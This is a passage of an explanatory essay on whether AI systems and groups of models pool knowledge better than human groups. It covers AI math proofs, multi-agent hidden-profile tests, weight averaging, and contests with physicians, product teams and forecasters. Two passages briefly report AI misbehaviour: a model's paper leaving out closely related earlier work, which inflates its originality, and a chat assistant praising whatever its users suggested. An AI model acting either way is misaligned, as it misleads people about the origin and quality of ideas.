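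So far the proof is of little use for deciding whether its ideas are borrowed or new. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a human-readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it unreadable. The proof may contain a surprising connection between distant fields, a very long calculation within one field, or both. Until somebody extracts the main ideas, mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true but not much about why.

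Three days later Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). This is an algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP problem. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities computed from a square table of numbers. Their formulas differ only in some plus and minus signs, but the proofs show that as the table grows, the permanent takes vastly more additions and multiplications to compute than the determinant. In *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called it the year's most important result in computational complexity so far. He was judging its importance, which doesn't depend on whether its ideas came from another field, from complexity theory or from nowhere in the literature.

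Even when mathematicians understand a proof, the sources of its ideas can be hard to trace. Wood notes that the model's original paper on unit distances left out closely related earlier work. Readers would assume that a human author who did this didn't know the work and had reached the ideas independently, but they cannot assume this of a model, which was probably trained on that work. Missing citations make a result look more original than it is and hide how much it owes to pooled knowledge.

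### Links that need a laboratory

A computer can check a mathematical proof, so a model can discard most of its failed ideas without involving anybody else. But a proposed treatment has to be tested in patients, because reasoning from published papers cannot settle whether it works. This can be slow. A 1989 trial of fish oil for Raynaud's lasted 17 weeks and gave encouraging results for some patients. Almost four decades later, omega-3 fatty acids are still only a possible addition to standard treatment, with a plausible mechanism but no high-quality clinical evidence.

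Literature-based links are also less reliable than they look. If one paper shows that A raises B and another shows that B worsens C, it doesn't follow that A worsens C. The first effect may be too small to matter, the two papers may have studied different patients, or A may also have an effect that cancels the first. If each finding has an 80% chance of being right, there is a 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% chance that both are. If the link holds in patients half the time when both are right, it has a 32% chance of being real.

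AI research systems show a similar drop in accuracy when they move from reporting findings to combining them. Kosmos, a system that Mitchener and colleagues described in *Kosmos* (2025), reads papers and analyses data for hours before writing a report. Independent scientists checked 102 statements from its reports and found that 85.5% of those based on data analysis were accurate, as were 82.1% of those based on the literature, but only 57.9% of those that synthesised several findings. The last figure is uncertain because the percentages imply that it rests on just 19 statements, 11 of them accurate. The system is also a year old, and newer models probably do better. Still, synthesis is what matters most for joining fields, and a user can't tell in advance which syntheses are wrong.

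An accuracy of 58% would be excellent for bold new hypotheses if they were easy to test. A chemist who can run a hundred reactions overnight would gladly accept those odds, but a clinical researcher who can run only one trial every few years would want much better ones, or at least a reliable ranking. For the program that placed fish oil 1,025th, testing every candidate above it in consecutive 17-week trials would have taken more than 330 years.

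*AI in Science*, a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain (Codreanu et al., 2026). On average, they said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that when AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking. The survey doesn't show how many of the untested hypotheses join distant fields, or how many came from AI. But where testing is already the bottleneck, a model that proposes more links between fields adds to the backlog. Better predictions of which links will hold up would help scientists test the good ones sooner.

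## Many models working together: exchanging messages or merging weights

Some problems require facts that no single model has. When a computer system fails, for example, one agent may be reading the network logs, another the hardware sensors and a third the software errors, and finding the cause may require combining all three. Agents can do this by sending each other text, much as people do. Copies of one model can also pool what they learn without using language, by averaging the changes to their weights.

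### Agents that keep facts to themselves

Groups of AI agents waste their members' knowledge much as human groups do. Li and colleagues built HiddenBench, a collection of 65 hidden profile tasks. Across 15 models, groups chose the right option 30.1% of the time after discussion, while a single agent with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time.

In one task, four agents play the leaders of a village who must choose where to evacuate it. All four know that a bridge leads to West City, where hotels have supplies, and that a tunnel leads to East Town, which offers shelter and volunteers. North Hill has only a school without much privacy. A mudslide has blocked the walking trails to it, but there is also a driveway. Each agent has one further fact:

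- The river is just below the level of the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire has blocked the supply truck.

The water from the dam will flood the bridge, and the fire has cut off the tunnel, so the village should take the driveway to North Hill. No agent can work this out alone. An agent that knows only where the truck was heading has no reason to avoid East Town, and the one that knows about the fire doesn't know where the truck is.

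This was also one of the three tasks that Li and colleagues gave to groups of four people, who had 15 minutes to chat online.

| Share of right answers on three tasks | Before discussion | After discussion | Individuals with all the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

GPT-4.1 did better than people when working alone with all the facts, but worse when working in groups. Discussion gave GPT-4.1 groups only 31% of the improvement that came with having every fact, compared with just over half for human groups. Three tasks and one model are too few to rank AI groups against human groups in general.

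The agents failed because they did not share the facts that only one of them had. When Li and colleagues put all of each agent's information into its first message, accuracy on 18 of the tasks rose from 3.7% to 92.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 17.3% to 98.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Unlike many human groups, the agents readily changed their answers once the facts had been shared, but they tended to agree on an answer before then. Agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which performed best in groups out of the 15 models, more often noted that a fact was new to them and asked for other facts.

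Simple remedies did little for GPT-4.1. Telling the agents that others might have different information raised accuracy on the three tasks to 36.7%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7%. Accuracy peaked after 15 rounds of discussion and then fell. Discussion added 35 percentage points in groups of three but less than one point in groups of seven. Having one agent in four argue against the others doubled GPT-4.1's accuracy, but it cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%.

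A short procedure worked much better. For two rounds, each agent shares one or two facts that bear on the decision and gives one reason why the leading option might be wrong. Before voting, each agent summarises the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty. On the 18 tasks, this raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 3.7% to 80.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3% to 72.7%. The gain may be smaller elsewhere because these tasks were unusually hard for groups. Gemini 2.5 Flash had scored 55.0% on the full set of 65 tasks without any special procedure.

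*Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) goes further and puts a controller in charge of the discussion. After every message, the agents report how likely they consider each option. If they are becoming confident without much new evidence, the controller asks the agent that disagrees most to challenge the leading answer. When the discussion gets repetitive, it asks the agent that has spoken least for a new fact. Across 12 models, this method beat fixed and unstructured discussion, and sometimes even beat agents that had all the facts from the start. It takes more computation, however, because the system tries out possible next moves before choosing one.

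The models in Li and colleagues' test, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025, so 30.1% is a poor guide to how GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1 would do. It is also unclear whether better models would solve the problem. In the same test, versions of GPT-5 reasoned better alone than the smaller and older GPT-4.1 mini but did not do much better in groups. Engineers can often avoid the problem by giving one model all the facts, but this is harder when the facts don't fit in one context or their owners won't release them.

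### The case for many models

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, expect the next step in the growth of intelligence to come from billions of people and AI agents working together, with institutions to settle their conflicts, rather than from one enormous mind. They argue that intelligence has always grown through new kinds of social organisation. Language let knowledge build up over generations without anyone having to reconstruct all of it, and writing and bureaucracy extended this further. For example, a Sumerian scribe who ran a system of grain accounts did not understand what it did for the economy.

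They also cite their own research on written reasoning. Models such as DeepSeek-R1 wrote out debates between several viewpoints, with questions and corrections, though nobody had trained them to do this. Strengthening this conversational style made their answers more accurate. This is good evidence that argument helps reasoning, but weaker evidence for using many models, because a single model wrote every side of the debate.

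Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, reply that a model's internal critics share its blind spots. If its training data lacked a certain chemical interaction, a critic made from the same model will generally miss it too. They want teams of models that differ in their training data and design. They expect such teams to search more widely, avoid settling on an answer too early, and allow some members to take risks while others stay cautious.

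Their example of settling too early is research on stomach ulcers. Doctors had two explanations, excess acid and bacteria, and an influential study in 1954 seemed to rule out bacteria. Research on bacteria nearly stopped, but a few dissenters carried on and turned out to be right in 1984. If everybody had drawn the same conclusion from the 1954 study, they might never have found the cause, and copies of one model could easily all draw the same conclusion.

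Singer and Garzino Demo also think AI teams can have these benefits without the friction that disagreement causes between people. AI teams could plausibly avoid hurt feelings and rivalry, but HiddenBench shows that agents can coordinate badly even without them.

In the blog post *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, the network scientist Petter Holme objects to the reasoning from human history in the essay by Evans and colleagues. Groups can also be collectively stupid, and Holme suggests that the diminishing returns in academic science show that collective intelligence doesn't scale well. If collective intelligence and collective stupidity now roughly balance, agents that have learned from human knowledge could run into the same limits as people. Holme doesn't claim to know that they will, and thinks researchers should find out instead of arguing from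 analogies, partly because some of those who promise a breakthrough have an interest in it. AI agents may also stop resembling people as developers optimise them for other ends, which would weaken the analogy for either conclusion.

### Does diversity beat ability?

Singer and Garzino Demo rely on more than analogy. They cite a theorem that Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004, which people often sum up as "diversity trumps ability". A problem in the theorem has a finite set of possible solutions, and each solution x has a value V(x). A problem solver is a rule φ that starts from any solution x and ends at a solution φ(x) that is at least as good. Members of a group take turns, each starting where another got stuck, until nobody can improve the result. The main assumptions are:

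- No solver reaches the best solution from every starting point.
- For every solution except the best, at least one solver can improve on it.
- One solver is better on average than any other.

Hong and Page conclude that, under certain conditions, a large enough group of randomly chosen solvers will outperform a group of the same size containing the best individuals from a much larger pool.

Suppose four designs have values of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a solver is equally likely to start from any of them. Solver A improves designs 1 and 2 to 3 but can't improve 3. Solver B improves 1 to 2 and 3 to 4 but can't improve 2. A ends with an average value of 3.25 and B with 3, so A is better. Ten copies of A working together still average 3.25 because they all get stuck at 3, but one A and one B working together always reach 4.

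The mathematician Abigail Thompson criticised the theorem in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society* in 2014. The pool is so large that it contains many copies of the best solver, so the "group of the best" is that solver repeated. The other group contains every kind of solver, and the theorem assumes that at least one of them can always make progress. The conclusion therefore follows almost directly from the assumptions, and Thompson argued that we can't learn anything from it about diversity among people. She also showed that the original statement was false without a further condition, such as no two solutions having the same value.

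Thompson's first point is less damaging when the theorem is applied to AI. No company could hire ten copies of its best engineer, but companies routinely run ten copies of the best model. Unlike copies of solver A, these models choose tokens at random, so a second attempt can succeed where the first got stuck. The more serious problem is the assumption that some other solver can always make progress. The theorem can't be used to show this for real models, and if they all get stuck in the same places, mixing them won't help.

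### How alike different models are

Models from different companies make very similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between two models' errors. For human forecasters, the correlation is typically 0.1 to 0.3. By the usual formula for correlated errors, the three models together are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to 2.1.

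Part of this correlation is unavoidable. If two perfect forecasters both give an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, they have made the same error without sharing any misconception. Exam questions don't have this problem because their answers are already settled, but models still agree on wrong answers more often than chance would predict. If a question has four options, two models that choose wrong options at random will agree a third of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found one pair, from Google and the company Writer, that agreed on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the two have no publicly known connection.

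More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, which is a drawback for a team of the best models. But the questions themselves may explain the correlation. Strong models get the ordinary questions right, so more of their remaining errors may be on questions with a very tempting wrong option or a mistake in the official answer.

Voting among many models can give worse results than using the best one alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%, but the vote did not always select the right answer. A team of models can use its knowledge better if it has another way to test answers, for example by running a program or checking a proof.

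Models may be similar in their internal representations as well as their answers. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis has been Validated* (Trask, 2026) describes new work by Cheng and others on the hypothesis that neural networks converge on the same representations of the world, whatever their data and design. Cheng's team found the representations inside language models so similar that a simple rotation and scaling can relate one model's to another's. If this holds widely, it will be easier to pass knowledge between different models, but each will have less knowledge that the others lack.

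### Teams and single agents at equal cost

Five agents that each send one message per round produce ten messages in two rounds. Comparing their result with that of one agent that answers once measures the effect of the extra computation as well as the effect of teamwork. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, controlled for the extra computation by giving teams and single agents the same number of tokens for written reasoning.

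They expected single agents to do at least as well, for a reason that comes from information theory. Let Y be the right answer, C everything a single agent can read, and M the messages that team members write on the basis of C. The messages cannot contain more information about the answer than the material they came from, so

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A summary may drop the sentence that mattered, and nobody downstream can restore it. But this only guarantees an advantage to an agent that makes perfect use of C. A model that overlooks things in a long, cluttered text may do worse than a team that divides it up and filters it.

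Tran and Kiela tested four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, on questions that require several facts in sequence. They compared single agents with five kinds of team, such as agents that debate and agents that each handle one step. With 500 tokens for reasoning, single agents averaged 39.0%, debating teams 38.0%, and teams that worked step by step 37.6%. Single agents were best, or statistically tied for best, at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens, where debating teams led by 37.0% to 29.0%. However, 100 tokens is too few for either to reason usefully.

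In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) audited nine published studies and found the same pattern. Teams had beaten a single answer from one agent in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these the advantage disappeared when the agent could answer several times and combine its answers. Teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average than single agents that gave repeated answers or had matched budgets.

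In one of the audited studies, by Choi and others, debating made a group of five agents less accurate. Averaged over 14 combinations of model and test, a simple vote on the answers the agents gave before the debate was right 74.7% of the time, compared with 71.5% for the debate. A single answer was right 67.0% of the time, so debate seems to help if it is compared only with a single answer.

The debate also cost more than five answers. If K agents talk for T rounds and each reads the others' latest messages, the tokens they use would pay for

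KT + (T − 1) × K(K − 1) × r

separate answers, where r is the answer's share of the tokens in one exchange. With five agents, two rounds and r = 0.5, the debate costs as much as 20 separate answers.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi uses a simple model to explain when discussion lowers accuracy. Suppose that in each round an agent with a wrong answer becomes right with probability a, and an agent with a right answer becomes wrong with probability b. If a share p of the agents start out right, the share changes by

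(1 − p) × a − p × b,

which is negative whenever p is above a/(a + b). If discussion corrects 30% of the wrong agents and misleads 10% of the right ones, the threshold is 75%. A group that starts at 50% gains ten points in the first round, and one that starts at 90% loses six.

The formula suggests that better models gain less from teamwork. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) reports such an effect from 260 combinations of models, tasks and team designs. Teamwork brought diminishing returns once a single agent reached about 45% accuracy on tasks with tools. But *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) points out that the effect is no longer statistically significant after a stricter correction, and that the earlier paper presents the 45% threshold as a practical rule rather than a general law.

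Most of this evidence is about sharing work rather than pooling knowledge. Tran and Kiela's teams were copies of one model, and any copy could have read the whole question, so none had separate knowledge to contribute. Singer and Garzino Demo's proposal for models with really different training remains open. Pooling should help most when each agent has evidence the others lack, but having such evidence isn't enough. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran debates on a hidden profile task with an openly available model, and the groups did worse than random guessing among the four options.

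### Averaging what copies have learned

Models can exchange their internal states instead of text, so the receiver doesn't have to process a message from scratch. *Prefill-Free Cross-Family KV Cache Transfer for Heterogeneous Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) describes a way to do this between models from different developers and tests it on HiddenBench. An agent's private fact still reaches the others only if the agent includes it in a message, so the method alone cannot fix agents' failure to share what they know.

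Models that merge their weights don't need to exchange messages. Hinton argues in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* that merging gives digital minds a decisive advantage in acquiring knowledge. Thousands of identical copies of a model can study different data and then average the changes to their weights, so that each benefits from what all of them studied. People cannot do this because no two brains have the same connections. They have to teach each other, which Hinton calls slow and painful.

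In an interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton estimates that copies of a model with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits at a time. *Hinton*, a set of unofficial notes on one of his lectures, puts a spoken sentence at about 100 bits. Conveying a trillion bits in speech would then take ten billion sentences, or almost 1,600 years of talking at one sentence every five seconds.

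Large models already train this way. The developer puts copies of the model on many groups of processors and gives each copy different text. Copy k works out a gradient g_k, a list of numbers that shows how changing each weight would affect the model's errors on its own text. The processors average the gradients, and every copy makes the same change:

new weights = old weights − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_K)/K.

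K is the number of copies, and η sets the step size. After the update, all copies are identical again and go on to the next batch of text. The average of the gradients equals the gradient of the average error, so the result is the same as if one copy had processed all K batches before changing its weights.

The copies therefore make training fast enough for the model to learn so broadly. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 57,000 years to read ten trillion tokens without a break. A developer can finish the reading in months by dividing it among thousands of copies. Hinton considers this the reason chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

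However, comparing a trillion bits with a hundred overstates how much knowledge the copies exchange, because the weight changes cannot contain more information about the text than the text itself does. If a thousand copies each read 10,000 tokens, at about 17 bits per token, they have read 170 million bits in total, which is almost 6,000 times less than a trillion. The copies could have sent each other the text with far less traffic. Exchanging weight changes saves each copy from having to study what the others have already studied, because a copy that receives the averaged change has already learned whatever the change contains.

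The copies' weights must also stay close together for averaging to work. Suppose a tiny model has two weights and its output is their product, which should be 1. One copy might learn the weights 2 and 0.5, and another 0.5 and 2. Both are right, but averaging their weights gives 1.25 and 1.25, whose product is about 1.56. Copies don't drift apart if they start from the same weights and average after every step. Two companies' separately trained models would drift apart, so they need another way to share knowledge, such as distillation.

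### Why models in use don't learn from each other

A company could in principle apply the same method to everything its copies encounter at work. A copy that had helped a chemist with a failed reaction would then pass the lesson on to all the others. In *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, Brown quotes Hinton: whenever one model learns anything, "all the others know it". This is truer of training than of ordinary use. The general models that most people use in late 2026 keep the same weights until the developer releases a new version. Continual learning, in which a model goes on learning after its release, is still mainly a research topic.

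One obstacle is forgetting. A model stores many facts in the same weights, so training it on new material can damage what it already knew. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, for instance, training a model to follow instructions made it worse at using tools. Developers can mix old material into the new, but then they have to keep repeating it. Another approach, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind proposed in 2017, protects the weights that old tasks depend on. It adds a penalty to the error on the new task:

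(λ/2) × Σ F_i × (θ_i − θ_i*)².

θ_i* is the old value of weight i, θ_i is its new value, F_i estimates how much the old tasks depend on it, and λ sets the strength of the protection. The penalty slows forgetting but also leaves the model less freedom to learn, and the conflict grows with every new task.

Averaging also weakens rare facts. If only one copy in 10,000 learns something, averaging shrinks the resulting weight change to one ten-thousandth of its size. This does little harm in training because important facts come up repeatedly, but the chemist's lesson may come up only once. Adding the changes instead of averaging them would preserve it, but 10,000 full-sized changes to the same weights could easily interfere with each other.

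Much of the information models handle at work is confidential. A law firm does not want a model to learn from its clients' files and then repeat them to a competitor. The firm can reduce this risk by keeping the documents on its own computers and sending out only the weight changes, a method Google began testing for its phone keyboard in 2017. Some risk remains, because researchers have reconstructed training examples from such changes. Most companies also have commercial reasons to keep what they know out of a model that their competitors use.

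Developers would lose some control over quality too. Before a release they can test a fixed set of weights for errors and dangerous behaviour, but a model that changed every hour would need testing all the time. Some users would also teach it falsehoods on purpose. In 2016, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of its launch after users got it to post abuse.

Training a separate model for each customer would solve the problem of confidentiality but would be very expensive. At one byte per weight, a copy of DeepSeek-V4 takes up 1.6 terabytes, so a million customers would need 1.6 million terabytes. The provider could also no longer save money by processing many customers' questions together on one set of weights. Adding a small set of weights for each customer and leaving the main model unchanged is much cheaper. This lets the model adapt to each customer but does not pool anything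 between customers.

For now, developers pool knowledge through weights mostly when they train a new version. Models already in use use text to share what they learn. One agent writes down what it has found, and others search the notes or read them at the start of a task. Evans and colleagues mention OpenClaw, a platform for agents that persist on a user's computer, and Moltbook, a social network on which agents post messages to one another.

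Text has a clear advantage over averaging weights for sharing specialist knowledge, because a fact that one agent has seen only once can reach every other agent in full. People can also read the notes, correct them, and restrict who sees them. But each reader has to find the right note and work through it, and a mistaken note can spread as easily as a correct one. The agent writing the notes also has to judge what it knows that the others don't, and the agents in HiddenBench were bad at this.

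## Direct comparisons between AI systems and human groups

A fair contest between an AI system and a group of people would give both sides the same problem, information, tools and time. One early contest came close. In May 2017, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat a team of five of China's leading Go professionals in the Chinese town of Wuzhen. The five could discuss every move, but they had come together as a team only for that game. Both sides saw the whole board, so no player had information the others lacked. All five had spent years studying the same game, so they had little to pool except ideas for moves and warnings about mistakes.

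AlphaGo's win over a small team of top Go players is good evidence that one system can beat a group of specialists at their own subject. But AlphaGo had learned mostly by playing against itself and could only play Go, so its advantage came from depth in one field. To test pooled knowledge, researchers need problems to which people from different fields can each contribute.

### New products at Procter & Gamble

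Developing a consumer product takes knowledge of both what a factory can make and what people will buy. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025) report an experiment on product development at Procter & Gamble (P&G), the American consumer goods company. The published version covers 791 employees, who each spent a day in an online workshop between May and July 2024. They were asked to propose a new product, package or way of selling in response to real problems from their own business units, such as baby care or grooming.

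The researchers assigned people at random to work alone or in pairs, with or without a chat tool based on GPT-4. Each pair had one member from research and development and one from the commercial side, as P&G's teams typically do at this early stage. Experts then rated each proposal from 1 to 10 without knowing which condition it came from.

| Condition | Proposals | Average quality, in standard deviations above people alone without AI | Share rated in the top tenth |
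|---|---|---|---|
| One person without AI | 154 | 0 | 5.8% |
| Pair without AI | 115 | 0.24 | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | 155 | 0.37 | 7.7% |
| Pair with AI | 126 | 0.39 | 15.0% |

People working alone with AI did about as well as pairs without it. Their average was slightly higher, but the difference is small enough to be due to chance. The effects are modest, since 0.37 standard deviations is a rise of about 9.6% in the rating.

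Some of this help was unrelated to replacing a colleague, since any worker can use a tool that drafts text and suggests ideas. Dell'Acqua and colleagues estimated that part from the pairs, who already had both kinds of expertise. The pairs still gained 0.15 standard deviations from AI (0.39 − 0.24), about 40% of what individuals gained. The other 60% of the individuals' gain would then come from AI doing part of a colleague's job. Dell'Acqua and colleagues call this split only indicative, and the pairs' gain was not statistically significant.

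The experts also rated how technical each proposal was. Among people working alone without AI, research staff leaned towards technical proposals and commercial staff towards marketing ones, but this divide disappeared among those working alone with AI. Pairs without AI had both kinds of knowledge between them, yet their proposals still clustered at the two extremes, probably because the more influential partner's outlook prevailed. As in the hidden profile experiments, a group could fail to use knowledge that its members had. In pairs with AI, the proposals formed a single cluster.

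AI led commercial staff to propose more technical products, but a technical proposal isn't necessarily sound engineering. The experts rated proposals made with AI higher for novelty and likely impact, and found no significant difference in feasibility.

AI also helped participants who gained little from a human colleague. Pairing two people who rarely worked on new products in their normal jobs raised quality by only 0.02 standard deviations, while giving one of them AI raised it by 0.32. For people who regularly did such work, AI raised quality by 0.43. Without AI, working in pairs seemed to help much only when at least one member did such work regularly, and those pairs gained 0.31.

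Human pairs were still better at picking their best idea. Everyone wrote five ideas and chose one to develop. Pairs without AI chose their best idea about half the time, compared with about 37% for individuals and pairs who used AI. This may be because the AI praised whatever its users suggested, where a colleague would have objected. Even so, AI users chose better ideas on average, because they had better ones to choose from. AI-assisted proposals also resembled each other more, so a company that collected hundreds of them would get fewer distinct ideas than it might expect from the individual ratings.

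All participants had the same background material and one day to work, but those with AI also got an hour of training in using it. Their proposals were much longer, at nearly 900 words for individuals, compared with about 380 for individuals without AI. Among people without AI, length did not predict ratings, which is some evidence that the experts weren't simply rewarding length.

The human teams were weaker than P&G's own teams would be. Most partners barely knew each other and met online for one day, so they had no time to learn what the other knew. At least one employee worked on every AI-assisted proposal, and participants had worked at the company for more than ten years on average. The experiment therefore compares one specialist using a broad model with two specialists working without one. The model is now more than two years old.

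### Diagnosing difficult cases

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), a Microsoft paper, compares an AI system with people more directly, in medical diagnosis. The test uses 304 cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published from its clinicopathological conferences, where a doctor reasons through a puzzling case before a pathologist reveals the answer. In Microsoft's version, the person or AI system making the diagnosis decides what to ask, which tests to order and when to commit to an answer. A separate language model, the Gatekeeper, has the case file and releases only the information requested. Both sides can therefore obtain the same facts if they know what to ask for.

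Microsoft's MAI-DxO system uses one model in five roles, according to DoNews's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) ("Top journal vindicates the 'AI doctor'"). One role is to keep a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, another is to choose up to three tests per round, and a third is to look for evidence against the leading diagnosis. The other two are to monitor costs and to check the reasoning for contradictions.

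Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced the latest results in October, alongside a paper in *Science*. MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of the journal's cases correctly, compared with 36% for physicians. On more typical cases, from a large database of emergency admissions, it scored 80% and physicians scored 47%. Its lead was large on both sets, but wider on the journal's rare diseases, where breadth of knowledge should matter most.

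The human participants were primary care doctors and general internists who worked alone, according to *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* ("Microsoft says its AI surpasses doctors' diagnosis in difficult cases"; Сизов, 2026). Hospitals normally give such cases to specialists or teams of doctors. Microsoft tested neither, so how a panel of specialists would have done is unknown. The doctors' 36% is a fair measure of what a patient could expect from one general physician working on a difficult case with nobody to consult.

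Tools greatly raised the physicians' score. KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reports that the physicians could use textbooks and the internet. Without these, physicians were right only 22% of the time, according to 박 (2026), in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* ("Better than doctors: Microsoft unveils diagnostic tool MAI-DxO"). The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* notes that 21 American and British doctors took part in an earlier round in 2025, which led to the claim that the system was four times as accurate as experienced physicians. A colleague in the right specialty might have raised the physicians' score more than a textbook did.

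The format also suits a language model because all the information is given as text, so a physician cannot examine the patient or notice how they walk into the room. The journal had published its cases with the diagnoses, and a model may have trained on some of them. This worry applies less to the emergency cases, which come from hospital records.

Most of MAI-DxO's lead over the physicians came from the single model underneath its panel of five roles. Сизов reports that GPT-5 with a short, simple prompt was right on 78.9% of the journal's cases, at an estimated cost of about $8,400 per case. Adding the five roles cut that cost by about $3,000 and raised accuracy by only about four percentage points. The roles helped other models more, raising GPT-5.5's accuracy from 72% to almost 87% and that of the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash from 46.4% to almost 69%. On emergency cases, GPT-5.5 scored about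 85% with or without the roles.

One case shows how the roles can help. The patient had fallen repeatedly for months, had weak legs, bruised easily, and had bleeding gums and missing teeth. GPT-5 alone focused on nerve disease, ordered several tests and ended with a vague explanation involving many factors. MAI-DxO connected the gums and teeth with an earlier gastric bypass and a diet containing little fruit. It suggested scurvy, and a vitamin C test confirmed the diagnosis. GPT-5 also played every role in MAI-DxO, so it presumably had information about scurvy but failed to connect it with the symptoms when used alone.

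### Mixed groups of physicians and models

Zöller and colleagues (2025) tested combinations of physicians and language models in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They took 2,133 written case descriptions and 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses that physicians had made for them, and had five language models diagnose the cases from the same text. A program then merged the lists from different sets of physicians and models. The physicians never talked to each other, so the human groups were formed only by combining their separate answers afterwards.

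Groups that combined physicians and AI models were more accurate than single physicians, single models, groups of only physicians and groups of only models. This held across medical specialties and levels of physician experience. Zöller and colleagues attribute the higher accuracy to physicians and models making different kinds of errors.

Physicians are less likely to list a wrong diagnosis that several models share, so the correct diagnosis can still rank first. Adding a physician to a group of five models can therefore help more than adding a sixth model, even if the physician is less accurate.

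The models in this study date from 2024 or earlier, and the benefit may shrink as models improve. MAI-DxO misses 17% of the journal's cases. If general physicians got 36% of those right, as they did overall, knowing exactly when to trust them would add 0.17 × 0.36, or about six percentage points. The real gain would probably be smaller, because the cases the system misses are likely to be harder for physicians too. Giving everyone an equal vote could even lower accuracy, as it did in the perception experiments when one partner was much better than the other. Specialists might add more than generalists, since they would be more likely to know what the system missed.

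### Forecasting against ten professionals

Forecasting allows a cleaner comparison. AI systems and human forecasters can read the same news, and they answer the same questions before anyone knows the outcome, so no model can have learned the answers in training. The forecasting website Metaculus runs seasonal tournaments for bots, programs that use language models to research questions and estimate probabilities. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval*, hand-picked professional forecasters answer some of the same questions. In spring 2026, 173 bots competed on 297 questions on topics such as Tesla's deliveries, and ten professionals answered 99 of them.

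For a yes-or-no question, the score that compares two sides is

100 × ln(p/q),

where p and q are the probabilities that the first and second side gave to what happened. If the professionals gave an event a 61% chance, the bots gave it 50%, and it happened, the professionals would lead by 20 points on that question.

Professional forecasters led bots by an average of 20 points per question in spring 2025. Metaculus wrote in its report headlines that professionals "Crush Bots" and, a few months later, that they "Maintain Clear Lead". By spring 2026 the lead had almost disappeared. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published in December 2026, Ben Wilson reports that the ten professionals led the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question on questions from May to August, which is a statistical tie. The professionals would get a lead of that size by giving an event about a 50.1% chance when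 the bots gave it 50%.

The human side here is much stronger than in the diagnosis study. It had ten professionals, whom Alexander, in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, describes as top superforecasters, people whose past predictions have been unusually accurate. But Metaculus merges each side's forecasts into one, so the professionals worked more like a crowd than like an oil company's team, whose members each do a different part of the job. The selection may also favour the bots slightly, because they were chosen for finishing at the top of a large field, which takes some luck, while Metaculus had chosen the professionals beforehand.

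The bots probably gained less than the professionals from merging their forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found an error correlation of 0.77 between models, which would make ten bots worth about 1.3 independent forecasters. Ten people with a correlation of 0.2 would be worth about 3.6. If those figures roughly apply here, a typical bot on the team must forecast better than a typical professional for the two teams to tie. This inference is rough because the figures come from older models and different questions, but it suggests that the bots' result owes more to each bot's skill than to having ten of them.

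The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported another likely tie in July 2026, on a test the institute runs. A commenter on the institute's earlier post, *How well can large language models predict the future*, had objected that the test compares a single model's forecast with the median of a crowd of superforecasters. Only the crowd benefits from averaging, which makes a tie more impressive for the model.

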